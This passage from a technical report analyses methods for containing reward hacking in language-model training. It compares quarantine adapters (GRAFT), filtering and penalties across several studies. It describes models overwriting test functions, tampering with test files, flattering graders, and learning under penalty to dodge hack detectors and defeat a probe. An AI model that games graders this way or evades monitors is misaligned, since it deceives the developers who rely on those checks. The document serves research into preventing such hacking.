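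### Adding a rule or going back to a checkpoint

Suppose a developer discovers a new kind of hack at step 150 of a quarantined run. They can add a detection rule for it and continue, or return to a checkpoint from before the hack appeared. None of the experiments above changed the detector partway through a quarantined run, so the developer has to choose based on how the method works.

A new rule stops further leakage but doesn't reverse what has already leaked. Anything the retained adapter learned from the same hack at step 120 remains. In the earlier example with logits, a hack starts at a logit of −4, or a probability of 1.8%. If the retained adapter has added 2 to the logit before the rule arrives, the model will still hack about 12% of the time after the quarantine is removed. Later honest episodes may reduce that rate.

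The developer therefore needs to know how much has leaked, which takes three steps:

1. Run the new rule over the stored episodes to find when the hack first appeared. The point at which half of all episodes are hacks is much too late, because the retained adapter learns from the first unlabeled ones.
2. Switch off the quarantine in the current model and in a checkpoint from before that point, and let both attempt the problems where the hack occurs.
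3. If the two hack equally rarely, add the rule and continue. If the current model hacks more, restore the checkpoint and train again with the rule in place.

Restoring the checkpoint means restoring both adapters and Adam's running averages, which would otherwise carry over information from the discarded steps. The developer could also train the quarantine on the stored hacks before resuming, so that it has already begun to learn the new kind. These hacks come from nearly the same model, so the quarantine is less likely to learn the style of an outside source.

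Wong and colleagues found some evidence that a second attempt can benefit from the first. They trained a probe on the hacks from three completed runs, then repeated those runs with a penalty based on the probe. Hacking did not break out in any of them, and the probe also suppressed it in seven runs with a different order of problems. However, the experiment used a penalty rather than a quarantine, and the environment had only one loophole. With several loopholes, the model could learn another unknown hack in the repeated run instead.

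Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps only if the checkpoint is early enough. Wang and colleagues stopped training on programming problems before hacking dominated, then fine-tuned the model on a selection of its own successful answers. At the checkpoint, the model solved 19.6% of the test problems honestly but already relied heavily on the leaked hints. Fine-tuning on randomly selected answers lowered the honest score to 15.9%, while selecting answers by gradient fingerprint raised it to 23.3%. A model trained without the loophole reached 36.5%.

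A hastily written rule can also do harm by sending honest work to the quarantine. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, uses rules that need little compute to find candidate hacks and a language model to judge them. The judge's instructions state that most candidates are false positives.

An invented example shows how quickly this happens with a rare hack. Suppose a batch of 10,000 episodes contains 100 with the new hack, and a rule catches 90 of them but also flags 3% of the other 9,900. The rule flags 387 episodes, of which 23% are hacks. If a judge confirms 80% of the flagged hacks and rejects 90% of the false alarms, about 102 flagged episodes remain, of which 71% are hacks. Recall falls from 90% to 72%, so 28 of the 100 hacks still update the retained adapter, but the number of honest episodes wrongly sent to quarantine drops from 297 to about 30.

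## What share of hacking episodes must be labeled

A detector can miss most hacks without having any blind spots. For example, if a developer pays people to read a random tenth of the episodes, those readers will find about a tenth of the hacks, including every common kind. When misses are random like this, the developer needs to know how low recall can fall before too much hacking remains after the deletion.

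### Random misses in the six small environments

Ward and colleagues tested this with their 135-million-parameter model in the six environments with intensifiers, flattery and unsorted lists. When an episode contained a hack that the detector could recognise, the detector flagged it with a probability of 100%, 50%, 25% or 10%. For each environment and flagging probability, they trained three models with GRAFT and three with a reward penalty.

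The models trained with GRAFT hacked less than the penalised models at every setting, but were often worse at the honest task. Ward and colleagues write that GRAFT "often" still reduced hacking significantly when 10% of recognisable hacks were flagged. They plot the results for each environment but do not discuss where the method fell short. Their summary therefore supports the claim that 10% can be enough, but not that it usually is.

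The true recall was lower than these percentages because the detector missed some kinds of hacks at every setting. The next table gives estimated recall over all hacks at the start of training, based on the initial hack rates given earlier. The last column shows the most that hacking can add to the reward.

| Task | Hacks the detector could recognise | Recall over all hacks at the 10% setting | Largest bonus for hacking |
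|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase | 33% | 3% | 1.0 |
| Add two numbers | 81% | 8% | 0.3 |
| Sort a list | 30% | 3% | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Questions about objects | 20% | 2% | 0.3 |
| Name a city's country | 59% | 6% | 0.3 |
| Answer a persona | 33% | 3% | 0.9 |

Recall then rises towards 10% if recognisable hacks come to dominate. The number of labeled hacks also affects the quarantine's head start. If the initial hack rates apply to all prompts, the detector would at first flag about six hacks per batch of 512 ordinary episodes in the addition task, and about one hack every 20 batches in the repetition task.

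The penalty was too small for a fair comparison at low recall. Ward and colleagues fixed it at 2 points for this test, but in their main comparison they chose 2, 5 or 10 points for each environment. At 10% recall, a recognisable hack loses only 0.2 points on average, which is less than the largest bonus in every row of the table. Because the misses are random, a developer who knows the recall could restore the average penalty by making each penalty ten times as large. A larger penalty would not fix the blind spots, which remain the main reason to prefer a quarantine here.

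Low recall also weakens GRAFT's anchor updates, which use the same 2-point penalty in these environments. One flattering phrase in an anchor episode earns 0.3 points and, if the detector can recognise it, loses 0.2 on average at the 10% setting. The anchor updates would therefore reward the retained adapter for flattery, so any hacking that remained at low recall may have come from the anchors rather than a routing failure. Repeating the test with anchor prompts that offer no way to cheat would show whether the anchors were the cause.

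### Why a few labels can be enough

The earlier example with two parameters per adapter shows how a small share of labels could have a large effect. The numbers are again invented. There is one kind of hack, and the detector flags a random share *r* of its occurrences. Both adapters start with *u* and *v* at 0.1, so neither has a head start.

Under GRAFT's routing, hacks train the retained adapter with an average weight of 1 − *r* and the quarantine adapter with an average weight of 1 + *r*, where *r* is recall. At 10% recall, the weights are 0.9 and 1.1. If each adapter's contribution grew in proportion to its weight, the retained adapter would still learn 45% of the hacking.

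But the small difference can compound, because the adapter with the larger *u* and *v* receives larger gradients. The table shows how often the model would hack after deletion if training continued until the full model hacked with 95% probability.

| Recall | One free number per adapter | Two parameters, equal steps | Two parameters, plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
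| 10% | 29% | 24% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% | 11% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 9% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The first column of results has no compounding, like the limiting case of LoRA. In the second column, both adapters would move equally far on an unflagged hack, as they can under Adam, before the routing weights scale their steps. Compounding is strongest in the last column.

In this example, the hack rate falls smoothly as recall rises, without a threshold. The adapter and the optimizer matter as much as the number of labels. Plain gradient descent at 10% recall leaves about as much hacking as the version without compounding does at 50%. The example leaves out honest episodes and anchor updates, so its percentages are not predictions for a real run.

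### Forest stories and Spanish stories

Experiments on knowledge have varied the labeled share in larger datasets. In Cloud and colleagues' forest-story experiment, forest stories made up 20% of the data. They varied the share of these stories that was labeled and trained at least five models with 28 million parameters each per setting.

After the deletion, they retrained each model on 64 forest stories to see how much of the ability came back. Whenever some labels were missing, routing still outperformed filtering after this retraining. With complete labels, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain. Shilov and colleagues describe routing as robust with as few as half of the unwanted examples labeled. However, part of the apparent removal came from the general damage to the model mentioned earlier.

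Shilov and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing models at the same level of general ability. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of English and Spanish stories. A quarter of the English stories had trusted labels, and the model was trained on these with the quarantine off, much like GRAFT's anchor updates. The rest of the English stories had no labels. They then removed the labels from an increasing share of the Spanish stories.

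For comparison, the researchers trained models after filtering the labeled Spanish out of the data. These filtered models quickly became better at Spanish once even a few Spanish stories remained. The routed models improved more slowly as the unlabeled share grew, with little change up to 20%. They were worse at Spanish than the filtered models at every share tested.

The routed model's English was somewhat worse than the filtered model's. When 1% of the Spanish lacked labels, it finished training with about the English loss the filtered model had reached after 80% of training. But its Spanish was nearly as poor as that of a model trained with perfect filtering. At any given level of English, it was also worse at Spanish than the model whose filter had missed 1%, so weaker training alone does not explain the removal.

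### Measuring leakage in tokens

A difference in loss doesn't show how much of the unlabeled Spanish the retained parameters learned. To estimate this, Shilov and colleagues converted the loss into an amount of text:

1. Train several ordinary models on all the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish.
2. Record each model's Spanish loss, which gives a curve from the amount of Spanish to the loss.
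3. Train a model with routing, delete the quarantine and measure its Spanish loss.
4. Use the curve to find how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

They then divide this amount by the amount of unlabeled Spanish in the routed run:

leakage rate = equivalent Spanish tokens ÷ unlabeled Spanish tokens

A rate of 0 means the deployed model learned nothing from the unlabeled Spanish, and a rate of 1 means it learned as much as an ordinary model would have. Filtering always has a rate of 1, since a filtered model trains normally on whatever the filter misses.

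The run described earlier had 144 million unlabeled tokens and an equivalent of 965,000, which gives a leakage rate of about 0.007. In the 64-million-parameter model, the rate stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled.

The unlabeled 40% of the Spanish is about 288 million tokens. A leakage rate of 0.02 therefore corresponds to 5.8 million tokens, or 0.8% of all the Spanish in the training data. A filter would have to catch more than 99% of the Spanish to leave so little, while the routed model needed labels for only 60%. As before, the uncorrected losses may understate the leakage.

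Leakage fell with each increase in model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters, at every share of missing labels. Shilov and colleagues consider this encouraging and contrast it with data-poisoning research, which found that the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. A filter with a fixed miss rate lets through more examples as the dataset grows, so it must become more accurate to offer the same protection.

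The same reasoning applies to the leakage rate, which is a proportion, because the larger models also trained on more text. If the amount of Spanish grew eightfold along with the model, the rate would have to fall to an eighth to keep the equivalent number of Spanish tokens constant. If a small, fixed number of hacking examples is enough to teach a model to hack, a falling leakage rate does not guarantee that a larger model is safer.

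### Half of the labels in a larger model

When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from their 400-million-parameter model's training data, the routed model scored 0.60 on the four restricted subjects after deletion, compared with 0.85 for a filtered model. On general text, the scores were 0.96 and 0.99. The score is again the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss. Results are averages over three training runs.

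General text teaches a model much of what it needs to predict a virology paper, such as grammar and common scientific terms, so a score of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the restricted knowledge leaked. In the researchers' experiment with children's stories, models that had never seen the restricted topics still scored an average of 0.78 on them.

Roland and colleagues let half of the labeled batches on restricted subjects update the core too, and sampled these subjects at three to four times their share of the data. The routed model's core therefore trained on more virology than the filtered model did, yet it was worse at virology after the modules were removed. This is hard to explain unless the modules took up much of the knowledge. Roland and colleagues suggest absorption as the reason but did not test it directly.

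They also tried training the core first and adding a LoRA adapter for each subject afterwards. With half the labels missing, this method scored 0.85, the same as filtering. The core had learned from the unlabeled virology text before the virology adapter existed, so the adapter could not absorb that learning. For reward hacking, this is another reason to add the quarantine before the model trains on unlabeled hacks.

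### Up to five billion parameters, with complete labels

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for larger models. All the text in this experiment was labeled correctly. They kept the virology module, deleted the other three and compared the result with a model trained on filtered data.

The routed models stayed close to the filtered ones at every size. Both scored lower on the deleted subjects as they grew, so the gap between them and ordinary models widened. Roland and colleagues did only one training run per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters.

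They believe the gap widens because more of a larger model's improvement at predicting nuclear physics papers comes from learning the physics itself, so deleting or filtering out that subject makes a bigger difference. A small model improves mostly by getting better at language in general, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned more of those general patterns.

This explanation has nothing to do with missing labels, and the filtered models followed the same trend. The experiment therefore shows that routing works in a 5-billion-parameter model when the developer can label everything, but not that larger models need fewer labels. The evidence on missing labels in pretraining consists of the Spanish experiments (up to 64 million parameters), the forest stories (28 million) and the single test at 400 million.

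### Why hacks may be harder to contain than Spanish

Unlike the amount of Spanish in a fixed dataset, the number of unlabeled hacks in reinforcement learning grows as the model hacks more. In the arithmetic game, the always-passing test appeared in 38% of episodes at its peak, or about 390 of the 1,024 in each batch. The detector caught all of them, but a detector with 10% recall would have missed about 350, which would then have updated both adapters.

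Preempted exploration would not help with these 350. When the misses are random, the unflagged hacks are the same kind as the flagged ones, so practising one produces more of both. The protection has to come from absorption or inoculation.

Hacking may also take less learning than Spanish, since a model has to see a great deal of Spanish before it can write a story, whereas a hack can be two lines of code that a pretrained model already knows how to write. In the earlier batch of 10,000 episodes, the detector missed 800 hacks. With a leakage rate of 0.02, the retained parameters would learn as much from those as from 16 ordinary hacking episodes. That might be harmless if training ended there. But if the deployed configuration were later trained on another exploitable task, even a slight tendency to hack could grow, as it did after Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with 1.2%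 hacks.

In the pretraining experiments, the retained and quarantined parameters were trained together from random values, so general and restricted knowledge could be stored in different parameters from the start. Ward and colleagues add their adapters to a trained model, which may already contain features for cheating. Roland and colleagues list the effect of later training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, as an open question for their method.

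A larger coding model may also find more kinds of hack and disguise them better, so the same detector could have lower recall. Spanish stories, by contrast, are no harder to recognise when a larger model trains on them. The Spanish trend was measured with the share of missing labels held constant as the model grew, but a developer may not be able to keep that share constant for hacks.

Some of these differences could also help the quarantine work. A single hack that always takes the same form involves less to learn than a language, so a few labeled examples may be enough to establish a feature for it. The results at the 10% setting are consistent with this.

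### Looking for a threshold

| Study | Parameters | Share labeled | Result after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues, six environments | 135 million | 100%, 50%, 25% and 10% of recognisable hacks | Less hacking than with a 2-point penalty at every share; often a large reduction even at 10% |
| Cloud and colleagues, forest stories | 28 million | Varied, up to 100% | More removed than by filtering whenever labels were incomplete |
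| Shilov and colleagues, Spanish | 64 million | 80% | Leakage rate of 0.007 |
| Shilov and colleagues, Spanish | 64 million | 60% or more | Leakage rate of at most 0.02 |
| Roland and colleagues, four subjects | 400 million | 50% | Score of 0.60 on deleted subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering |
| Roland and colleagues, model sizes | 50 million to 5 billion | 100% | Close to filtering at every size |

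This table doesn't establish a minimum share. The studies measure different things, and a leakage rate or a score based on loss can't be converted into a hack rate. The lowest labeled shares come from the smallest tasks. Ward and colleagues tested a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, but at only one labeled share, 20% of the hacks, so their experiment can't show where the method begins to fail.

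A developer could look for the threshold in their own training run by hiding some of the labels. If the detector flags 1,200 hacks per batch, the developer can train one copy of the model with all 1,200 flags and another with a random 600, then compare how often the two deployed configurations hack. People would have to measure this by checking a sample of episodes, since the detector can't count the hacks it misses. If halving the labels makes little difference, more labels of the same kind would probably not help much either. If hacking rises sharply, recall matters at this level of labeling, and the developer should improve the detector before relying on the quarantine. The test measures only the effect of random misses, because hiding labels at random still leaves some labeled examples of every common kind of hack that the detector can recognise.

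## Quarantining, filtering or penalising when the labels are imperfect

A developer with an imperfect detector could drop the flagged episodes from training or reduce their reward instead of building a quarantine. Both alternatives are simpler to build, so a quarantine is worthwhile only if it deals better with the hacks that the detector misses.

### Eight attempts under three methods

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times. Three attempts are hacks, and the detector flags two of them. Two are honest successes, and the detector wrongly flags one. The other three are honest failures. The hacks and honest successes each earn a reward of 1, and the failures earn 0. The table gives each attempt's advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation, when the penalty removes the whole reward.

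| Attempt | Filtering | Penalty | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged hacks (two) | Dropped | −0.25 | +0.6, quarantine only |
| Missed hack | +0.6 | +0.75 | +0.6, both adapters |
| Honest success | +0.6 | +0.75 | +0.6, both adapters |
| Honest success, flagged by mistake | Dropped | −0.25 | +0.6, quarantine only |
| Honest failures (three) | −0.4 | −0.25 | −0.4, both adapters |

Every method reinforces the missed hack and the honest success equally, because the training program can't tell them apart. Apart from anchor updates, filtering and quarantining train the retained parameters on the same five attempts with the same advantages. Under filtering, the retained parameters alone learn the missed hack, whereas a quarantine may absorb some of it and may also absorb some of the honest skill.

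The methods differ more in how they treat flagged hacks. A penalty favours the kinds of hack that the detector misses, and a quarantine does not. Filtering falls in between, because it reinforces missed hacks but not flagged ones, which gradually shifts the mixture towards the missed kinds. When the detector flags an honest success by mistake, a penalty punishes it, filtering discards it, and a quarantine stores it in parameters that the developer will delete.

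Filtering works less well as hacking becomes more common. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. If 20 of 100 attempts are hacks, two hacks and 72 honest attempts remain after filtering. If 90 are hacks, the same detector leaves nine hacks and nine honest attempts, so half of the remaining training data is hacks.

None of this switching happens in a fixed dataset, so the comparison between filtering and a quarantine is cleaner there.

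### Terminal Wrench

Ward and colleagues made this comparison in their largest experiment, in which they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts from Terminal Wrench. This dataset contains 331 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, and the grading of every task has a weakness that the agent can exploit. Stronger models produced the transcripts, generating honest ones from ordinary prompts and hacks from a prompt that told them to get past the grader without doing the work. Ward and colleagues removed that prompt from the transcripts before training.

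The experiment used 232 tasks for training and another 99 for testing. Half of the training transcripts were hacks, and a random 20% of the hacks had labels. So every 100 transcripts included 50 honest solutions, 10 labeled hacks and 40 unlabeled hacks. Dropping the labeled hacks would only reduce the share of hacks from 50% to about 44%.

| Method | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| No intervention | The model trains on everything |
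| Filtering | The researchers drop the 10 labeled hacks |
| Perfect filtering | The researchers drop all 50 hacks |
| Gradient ascent | Training makes the labeled hacks less likely |
| Inoculation prompting | Every transcript carries an instruction to hack, absent at test time |
| Inoculation adapter | The quarantine trains on the labeled hacks first and is then frozen |
| Two adapters, no routing | Both adapters train on everything, and the researchers delete one |
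| GRAFT | The labeled hacks update only the quarantine |

(Perfect filtering is a yardstick, since it needs a label for every hack.)

Each trained model then worked on the 99 held-out tasks for up to 64 turns. A script graded each solution, and a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged whether the transcript contained a hack. A solution counted as correct only if it passed the script and the judge did not flag it. The researchers tested the models with ordinary prompts and again with the prompt that had produced the hacks, under which an honest solution counts as a failure.

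When the prompt asked for hacks, the GRAFT model hacked on none of the tasks. The model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on about 30%, as did the original Qwen3-32B, and the two adapters without routing hacked on roughly 80%. GRAFT also solved about as many tasks honestly as perfect filtering did. The researchers read the GRAFT model's transcripts and found that it had attempted an honest solution every time, with no failed attempts to hack.

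Zero hacks in 99 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but the gap from 30% is far too large to be chance. The result is also strange. If the quarantine had only kept the training hacks out of the deployed configuration, the model should have behaved like the one trained without any hacks, which still followed the instruction in 30% of cases. Instead, GRAFT made the model less likely to hack than it was before training.

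The explanation may be that the retained adapter learns to counteract the quarantine's effect, as described earlier for models that already hack, but Ward and colleagues did not test this. They note that a developer may not want a model that refuses such an instruction, since people have good reasons to ask an agent to look for flaws in a grader. They present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a tendency.

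With ordinary prompts, every method except filtering and no intervention hacked on fewer than about 5% of the tasks. The two adapters without routing were also below that level, and they solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that routing helped under the conditions in which most people would use the model. It suggests that filtering out a fifth of the hacks was not enough, though the researchers made only one attempt per task for filtering and for no intervention, compared with four for most other methods.

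The researchers also trained only one model per method, so a different random seed might change the order of methods with similar results. Hacks that the judge missed would have counted as correct solutions. Because the labels were a random sample, the experiment does not test what happens when they miss a whole kind of hack, which is the main argument for quarantining. A better test would label only some kinds of hack, such as forged output files, and then count the other kinds under ordinary prompts, over several seeds.

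### Training on the hacks first

Researchers train an inoculation adapter only on the labeled hacks, then freeze it while the retained adapter learns from the unlabeled data. In the Terminal Wrench version, 1% of the updates in this second stage were anchor updates, as in GRAFT.

The method is attractive because it needs no detector during the main training run. A developer can collect a set of hacks once, train on them, and then run ordinary training with an extra frozen component. Training on the labeled hacks first also guarantees a head start, which a quarantine gets only if detectable hacks appear early.

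GRAFT still did better in the Terminal Wrench experiment. With ordinary prompts, models trained with either method hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so only the test with the hacking prompt could show a clear difference in hacking. The conditions also favoured a frozen adapter, because the labeled hacks were representative of the unlabeled ones. If the labels had missed a whole kind of hack, the adapter would have had to inoculate the model against hacks absent from its training data, and it could not have improved as more examples appeared.

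Inoculation adapters would probably be even harder to use in reinforcement learning, where Ward and colleagues did not try them. A frozen adapter that makes the model hack from the first step would leave few honest successes to learn from, and it would not cover hacks that the model discovers later. Preventative steering, which also adds a fixed push towards hacking, only partly worked in the arithmetic game.

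A developer could also combine the two methods by first training the quarantine on known hacks and then continuing to train it. In the earlier example with two parameters per adapter, this worked much better than freezing the quarantine.

### Biology on Wikipedia

In Terminal Wrench, the researchers chose at random which hacks to leave unlabeled. Shilov and colleagues tested a quarantine against a real classifier's errors, but they quarantined knowledge of biology rather than hacking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labeled each article with whichever of 64 topics Wikipedia's own classification service scored highest. Biology accounted for 3.7% of the tokens.

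Each article has only one topic under this scheme, so a page about a disease may explain a good deal of cell biology and still count as medicine. Because these misses are systematic, they resemble a detector's blind spots more closely than random omissions do.

The researchers compared the quarantine with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, where much of the unlabeled biology was likely to be. The filtered models trained for the same number of steps as the others.

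| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, compared with no filtering | Better | Better | Slightly worse |
| Knowledge of neighbouring subjects | Best of the three | Worst of the three | In between |
| Biology remaining | Most | Less | Least |
| Fine-tuning steps to relearn biology | 325 | 350 | 350 |

The second and third rows are the main result. The strict filter removed more biology than the weak one, but it also removed a lot of medicine and chemistry. The quarantined model trained on those articles and learned something from them, yet it ended up with less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. This was also true at any given level of general knowledge, so weaker training does not explain the whole difference.

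A developer training a coding model faces a similar choice of filters. A rule that drops every episode in which the model edits a test file would catch many hacks but also discard the legitimate edits that programmers routinely make. Such losses can be large. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it removes is harmless. Using it would remove over 8% of the training data.

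The last row comes from a test of how deeply the method had removed the knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training, needed only 50 steps of about 260,000 biology tokens each, or about 13 million tokens in total. The quarantined and strictly filtered models each needed about 92 million.

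Some of that durability may arise because the quarantined model is weaker overall. To check this, the researchers also fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the quarantined model's level of general knowledge. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the quarantined model relearned biology at the same pace as the weakly filtered one. Deletion was therefore about as lasting as filtering in this test, but not clearly more lasting.

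An ordinary model reached the same general knowledge as the quarantined model with less training compute. Shilov and colleagues give the difference as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The gap between the quarantined and filtered models was larger, because the filtered models spent the steps they saved on other subjects and overtook the ordinary model. These results are averages over three training runs, which makes them more reliable than those from Terminal Wrench. But they may not carry over to reward hacks, because a model needs a great deal of text to learn biology and may need very little to learn a hack.

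### Penalties and filtering on LeetCode

The best evidence on penalties and filtering in reinforcement learning comes from a benchmark by Wong and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems for 400 steps, with 256 attempts per step, and repeated every experiment with ten seeds. A loophole let the model overwrite the function that ran the tests. They counted a run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the model's success rate fell below half its original level. They measured programming skill on separate problems with the loophole closed. Before this training, the model solved about 12% of these problems.

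Penalising attempts that a probe or a language-model judge flagged did not prevent hacking in most runs. It also kept the model from gaining most of the programming skill it should have learned. With the judge, the final model was slightly better at programming than the untrained one, and with the probe it was slightly worse. Both were much worse than a model trained without the loophole.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), reported more encouraging results. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. Some interventions also worked well in the later benchmark, but a developer who only adds a detector to the reward should not expect to do as well.

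#### How accurate a detector has to be

The earlier comparison of rewards at 90% accuracy extends to other detectors whose errors are random. Code that passes the tests earns 3.5 points, code that only compiles earns 0.5, and a flag costs 3. Let *a* be the detector's accuracy on both hacks and honest attempts, and *s* the share of honest attempts that succeed. If all the code compiles, the average rewards are

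hack: 3.5 − 3*a*

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3*s* − 3(1 − *a*)

Honest attempts earn more only when *s* is greater than 2(1 − *a*).

| Accuracy | Average reward for a hack | Honest attempt, 35% solved | Solve rate at which honesty breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | 100% |

(Wong and colleagues give the two rewards in the first row. The others follow from the formulas.)

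Before training, the model solved about 20% of the training problems, the break-even point for a detector with 90% accuracy. Its solve rate on many individual problems would have been lower. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so on a problem the model never solves, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest failure earns 0.2. This is one reason easier problems held back hacking.

A larger penalty lowers the required solve rate. With a penalty of six points instead of three, the required rate is only 20% for a detector with 70% accuracy. No penalty helps if the detector is no better than chance, because it then penalises honest attempts as often as hacks.

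#### Stronger and weaker signals

Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the detector influenced training. They made the penalty proportional to the detector's score, applied a fixed penalty above a threshold, or dropped the flagged attempts, which they call *screening*. They also varied the penalty's size and the threshold.

When the signal was weak, because penalties were small or recall was low, the model learned to hack despite occasionally losing reward, without needing to evade the detector. Stronger signals suppressed hacking better but put more pressure on the model to change in ways the detector could not track. With a proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of the runs ended up giving almost only wrong answers.

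Under a penalty, the model first moved to hacks that the probe already missed, then changed its internal activity so that the probe stopped working. When the researchers filtered out the flagged attempts instead, the model's internal activity did not change in this way, but the model could still use hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With judges that read only the text of the answer, filtering worked no better than a penalty.

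Four judges performed about equally well on a test set before training, but training against them produced different results. Models trained against GLM 5.1, the most effective judge, solved 19.4% of the problems. Those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%, barely more than the untrained model. Extra reasoning made Qwen3 235B a better judge by the end of training but made GLM 5.1 a worse one.

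The researchers then combined their findings in two other environments, using a more sensitive threshold, easier problems, a stronger judge, and filtering with the probe. In medical conversations, where the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the improved judge lowered hacking by 23.2 percentage points without reducing performance, and the improved probe did almost as well. In the biography task, where the model could hack by inventing facts, the judge lowered hacking by 86.2 points but the probe lowered it by only 9. A penalty can evidently work with a good detector, but Wong and colleagues conclude that no method they tried fully removed hacking without affecting performance.

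Nobody has yet compared penalties and filtering with a quarantine using the kind of detector that a commercial developer would choose.

### Which method to use

The first thing to try is closing the loophole. If the flags cluster in a few environments, fixing or removing those environments also stops the hacks that the detector misses there. Wong and colleagues likewise say that better monitoring is no substitute for careful design. The choice between quarantining, filtering and penalising applies to the loopholes that remain.

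Filtering is enough when few hacks would get through, which depends as much on how common hacks are as on the detector. To get the share of hacks below 1% without dropping honest episodes, a filter needs a recall of about 51% if hacks make up 2% of the data, 96% if they make up 20%, and 99% if they make up half, as in Terminal Wrench. Even 1% may be too much, judging by the fine-tuning data of Khalifa and colleagues. Filtering suits fixed datasets best. In reinforcement learning, a developer who filters should watch the share of flagged episodes and stop the run if it rises, because the episodes that pass the filter are then increasingly likely to be hacks.

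A penalty is worth its risk when the detector's misses are close to random and the model solves enough problems honestly to have an alternative to hacking. Human readers who check a random sample of episodes miss hacks more randomly than most automatic detectors do, but the penalty must be large enough to make up for the episodes they don't read. A strong judge with a sensitive threshold may also work. When the detector is a probe, Wong and colleagues recommend filtering instead.

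Sometimes only a change in the reward can help. Quarantining leaves the reward as it is, so it cannot help once the model has stopped attempting the intended task. Ward and colleagues made a version of their list-sorting task in which the model could not easily tell which prompts rewarded it for copying the list unsorted, and it copied the list on every prompt. The quarantined model then had no attempts at sorting to learn from and did not learn to sort, while a penalised model did slightly better.

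A quarantine is worth using when the detector probably has blind spots, hacks are too common for a filter, and the hacks it detects have something in common with those it misses. The method did so well in the small environments with intensifiers and flattery because they met all three conditions. In a new coding environment, the third condition is the hardest to judge. Quarantining also requires extra engineering and a source of anchor episodes, and the model may lose some honest skill. The total overhead may be higher than in the Wikipedia experiment, where it was 5 to 6% of compute. In that experiment, the model learned everything from scratch and had far more retained parameters than quarantined ones.

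A developer who is unsure which method to use can run a small comparison first. It should include the two adapters without routing, because they need no labels and matched GRAFT in Terminal Wrench under ordinary prompts. If they do as well as the quarantine, the detector's flags are not improving the result.

### Dividing the work between two detectors

Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several detectors could use some to change the reward and others to route episodes. Suppose one detector is a script that compares the test files with the originals, and the other is a language model that checks each transcript. The script makes few mistakes about the one thing it checks, so a penalty based on it would rarely punish honest work. The language model covers more kinds of hack, but its errors are less predictable, so its flags are safer as routing labels, where the model being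 trained gains nothing by fooling it.

Applying the script's penalty everywhere would eliminate tampering with test files, so the quarantine would lose its easiest source of labeled hacks. The penalty could also undo the preempted exploration that probably protected the model in the arithmetic game.

Restricting the penalty to anchor episodes avoids most of this. The script would lower the reward for tampering only when the quarantine is switched off, while flags from either detector would send ordinary episodes to the quarantine. The deployed configuration would then learn not to tamper, while the full model could keep doing so. Ward and colleagues did something similar with a single detector in their six small environments, but nobody has tried it with two.

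A developer might prefer to keep one detector out of training and use it to check the finished model. This works only if it fails in different ways from the detector used in training. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used for the penalty dropped by 43%. Three other judges that were not used in training lost between 30% and 34% on the same episodes. When one language model sets the penalties, a second is therefore a poor check, and hidden tests or human readers would be better.

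## Honest coding skill lost when the quarantine is deleted

Removing every hack by deleting the quarantine is of little use if the model also loses its new programming skill. Honest skill can be lost in three ways. The detector can flag honest episodes, so that training on them updates only the quarantined parameters. The quarantine can absorb skill from honest episodes that the detector did not flag. Or the model can hack so often that it never practises honest programming.

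### False alarms while hacks are still rare

In the earlier batch of 10,000 episodes, the detector caught 60% of 2,000 hacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of 8,000 honest episodes. Suppose the same detector works on a batch from early in training, when only 100 episodes are hacks:

| | Hacks | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 248 | 308 |
| Unlabeled | 40 | 9,652 | 9,692 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

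Precision falls from about 86% to about 20%, so about four in five flagged episodes are now honest, although the detector is no worse than before. Little honest training is lost directly, because the retained adapter still learns from 97.5% of the honest episodes. But the flagged episodes shape which features the quarantine develops first, and a quarantine that learns honest programming early also absorbs more of it from unlabeled episodes.

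We can roughly estimate the size of this effect by replacing the hack with honest skill in the earlier example with two parameters per adapter. Without false alarms or anchor updates, two equal adapters each learn half of the skill. If the detector flags 2.5% of honest episodes, the quarantine ends up with 51% to 57% of the skill, depending on the adapter and the optimizer. If it flags 10%, the range is 55% to 76%.

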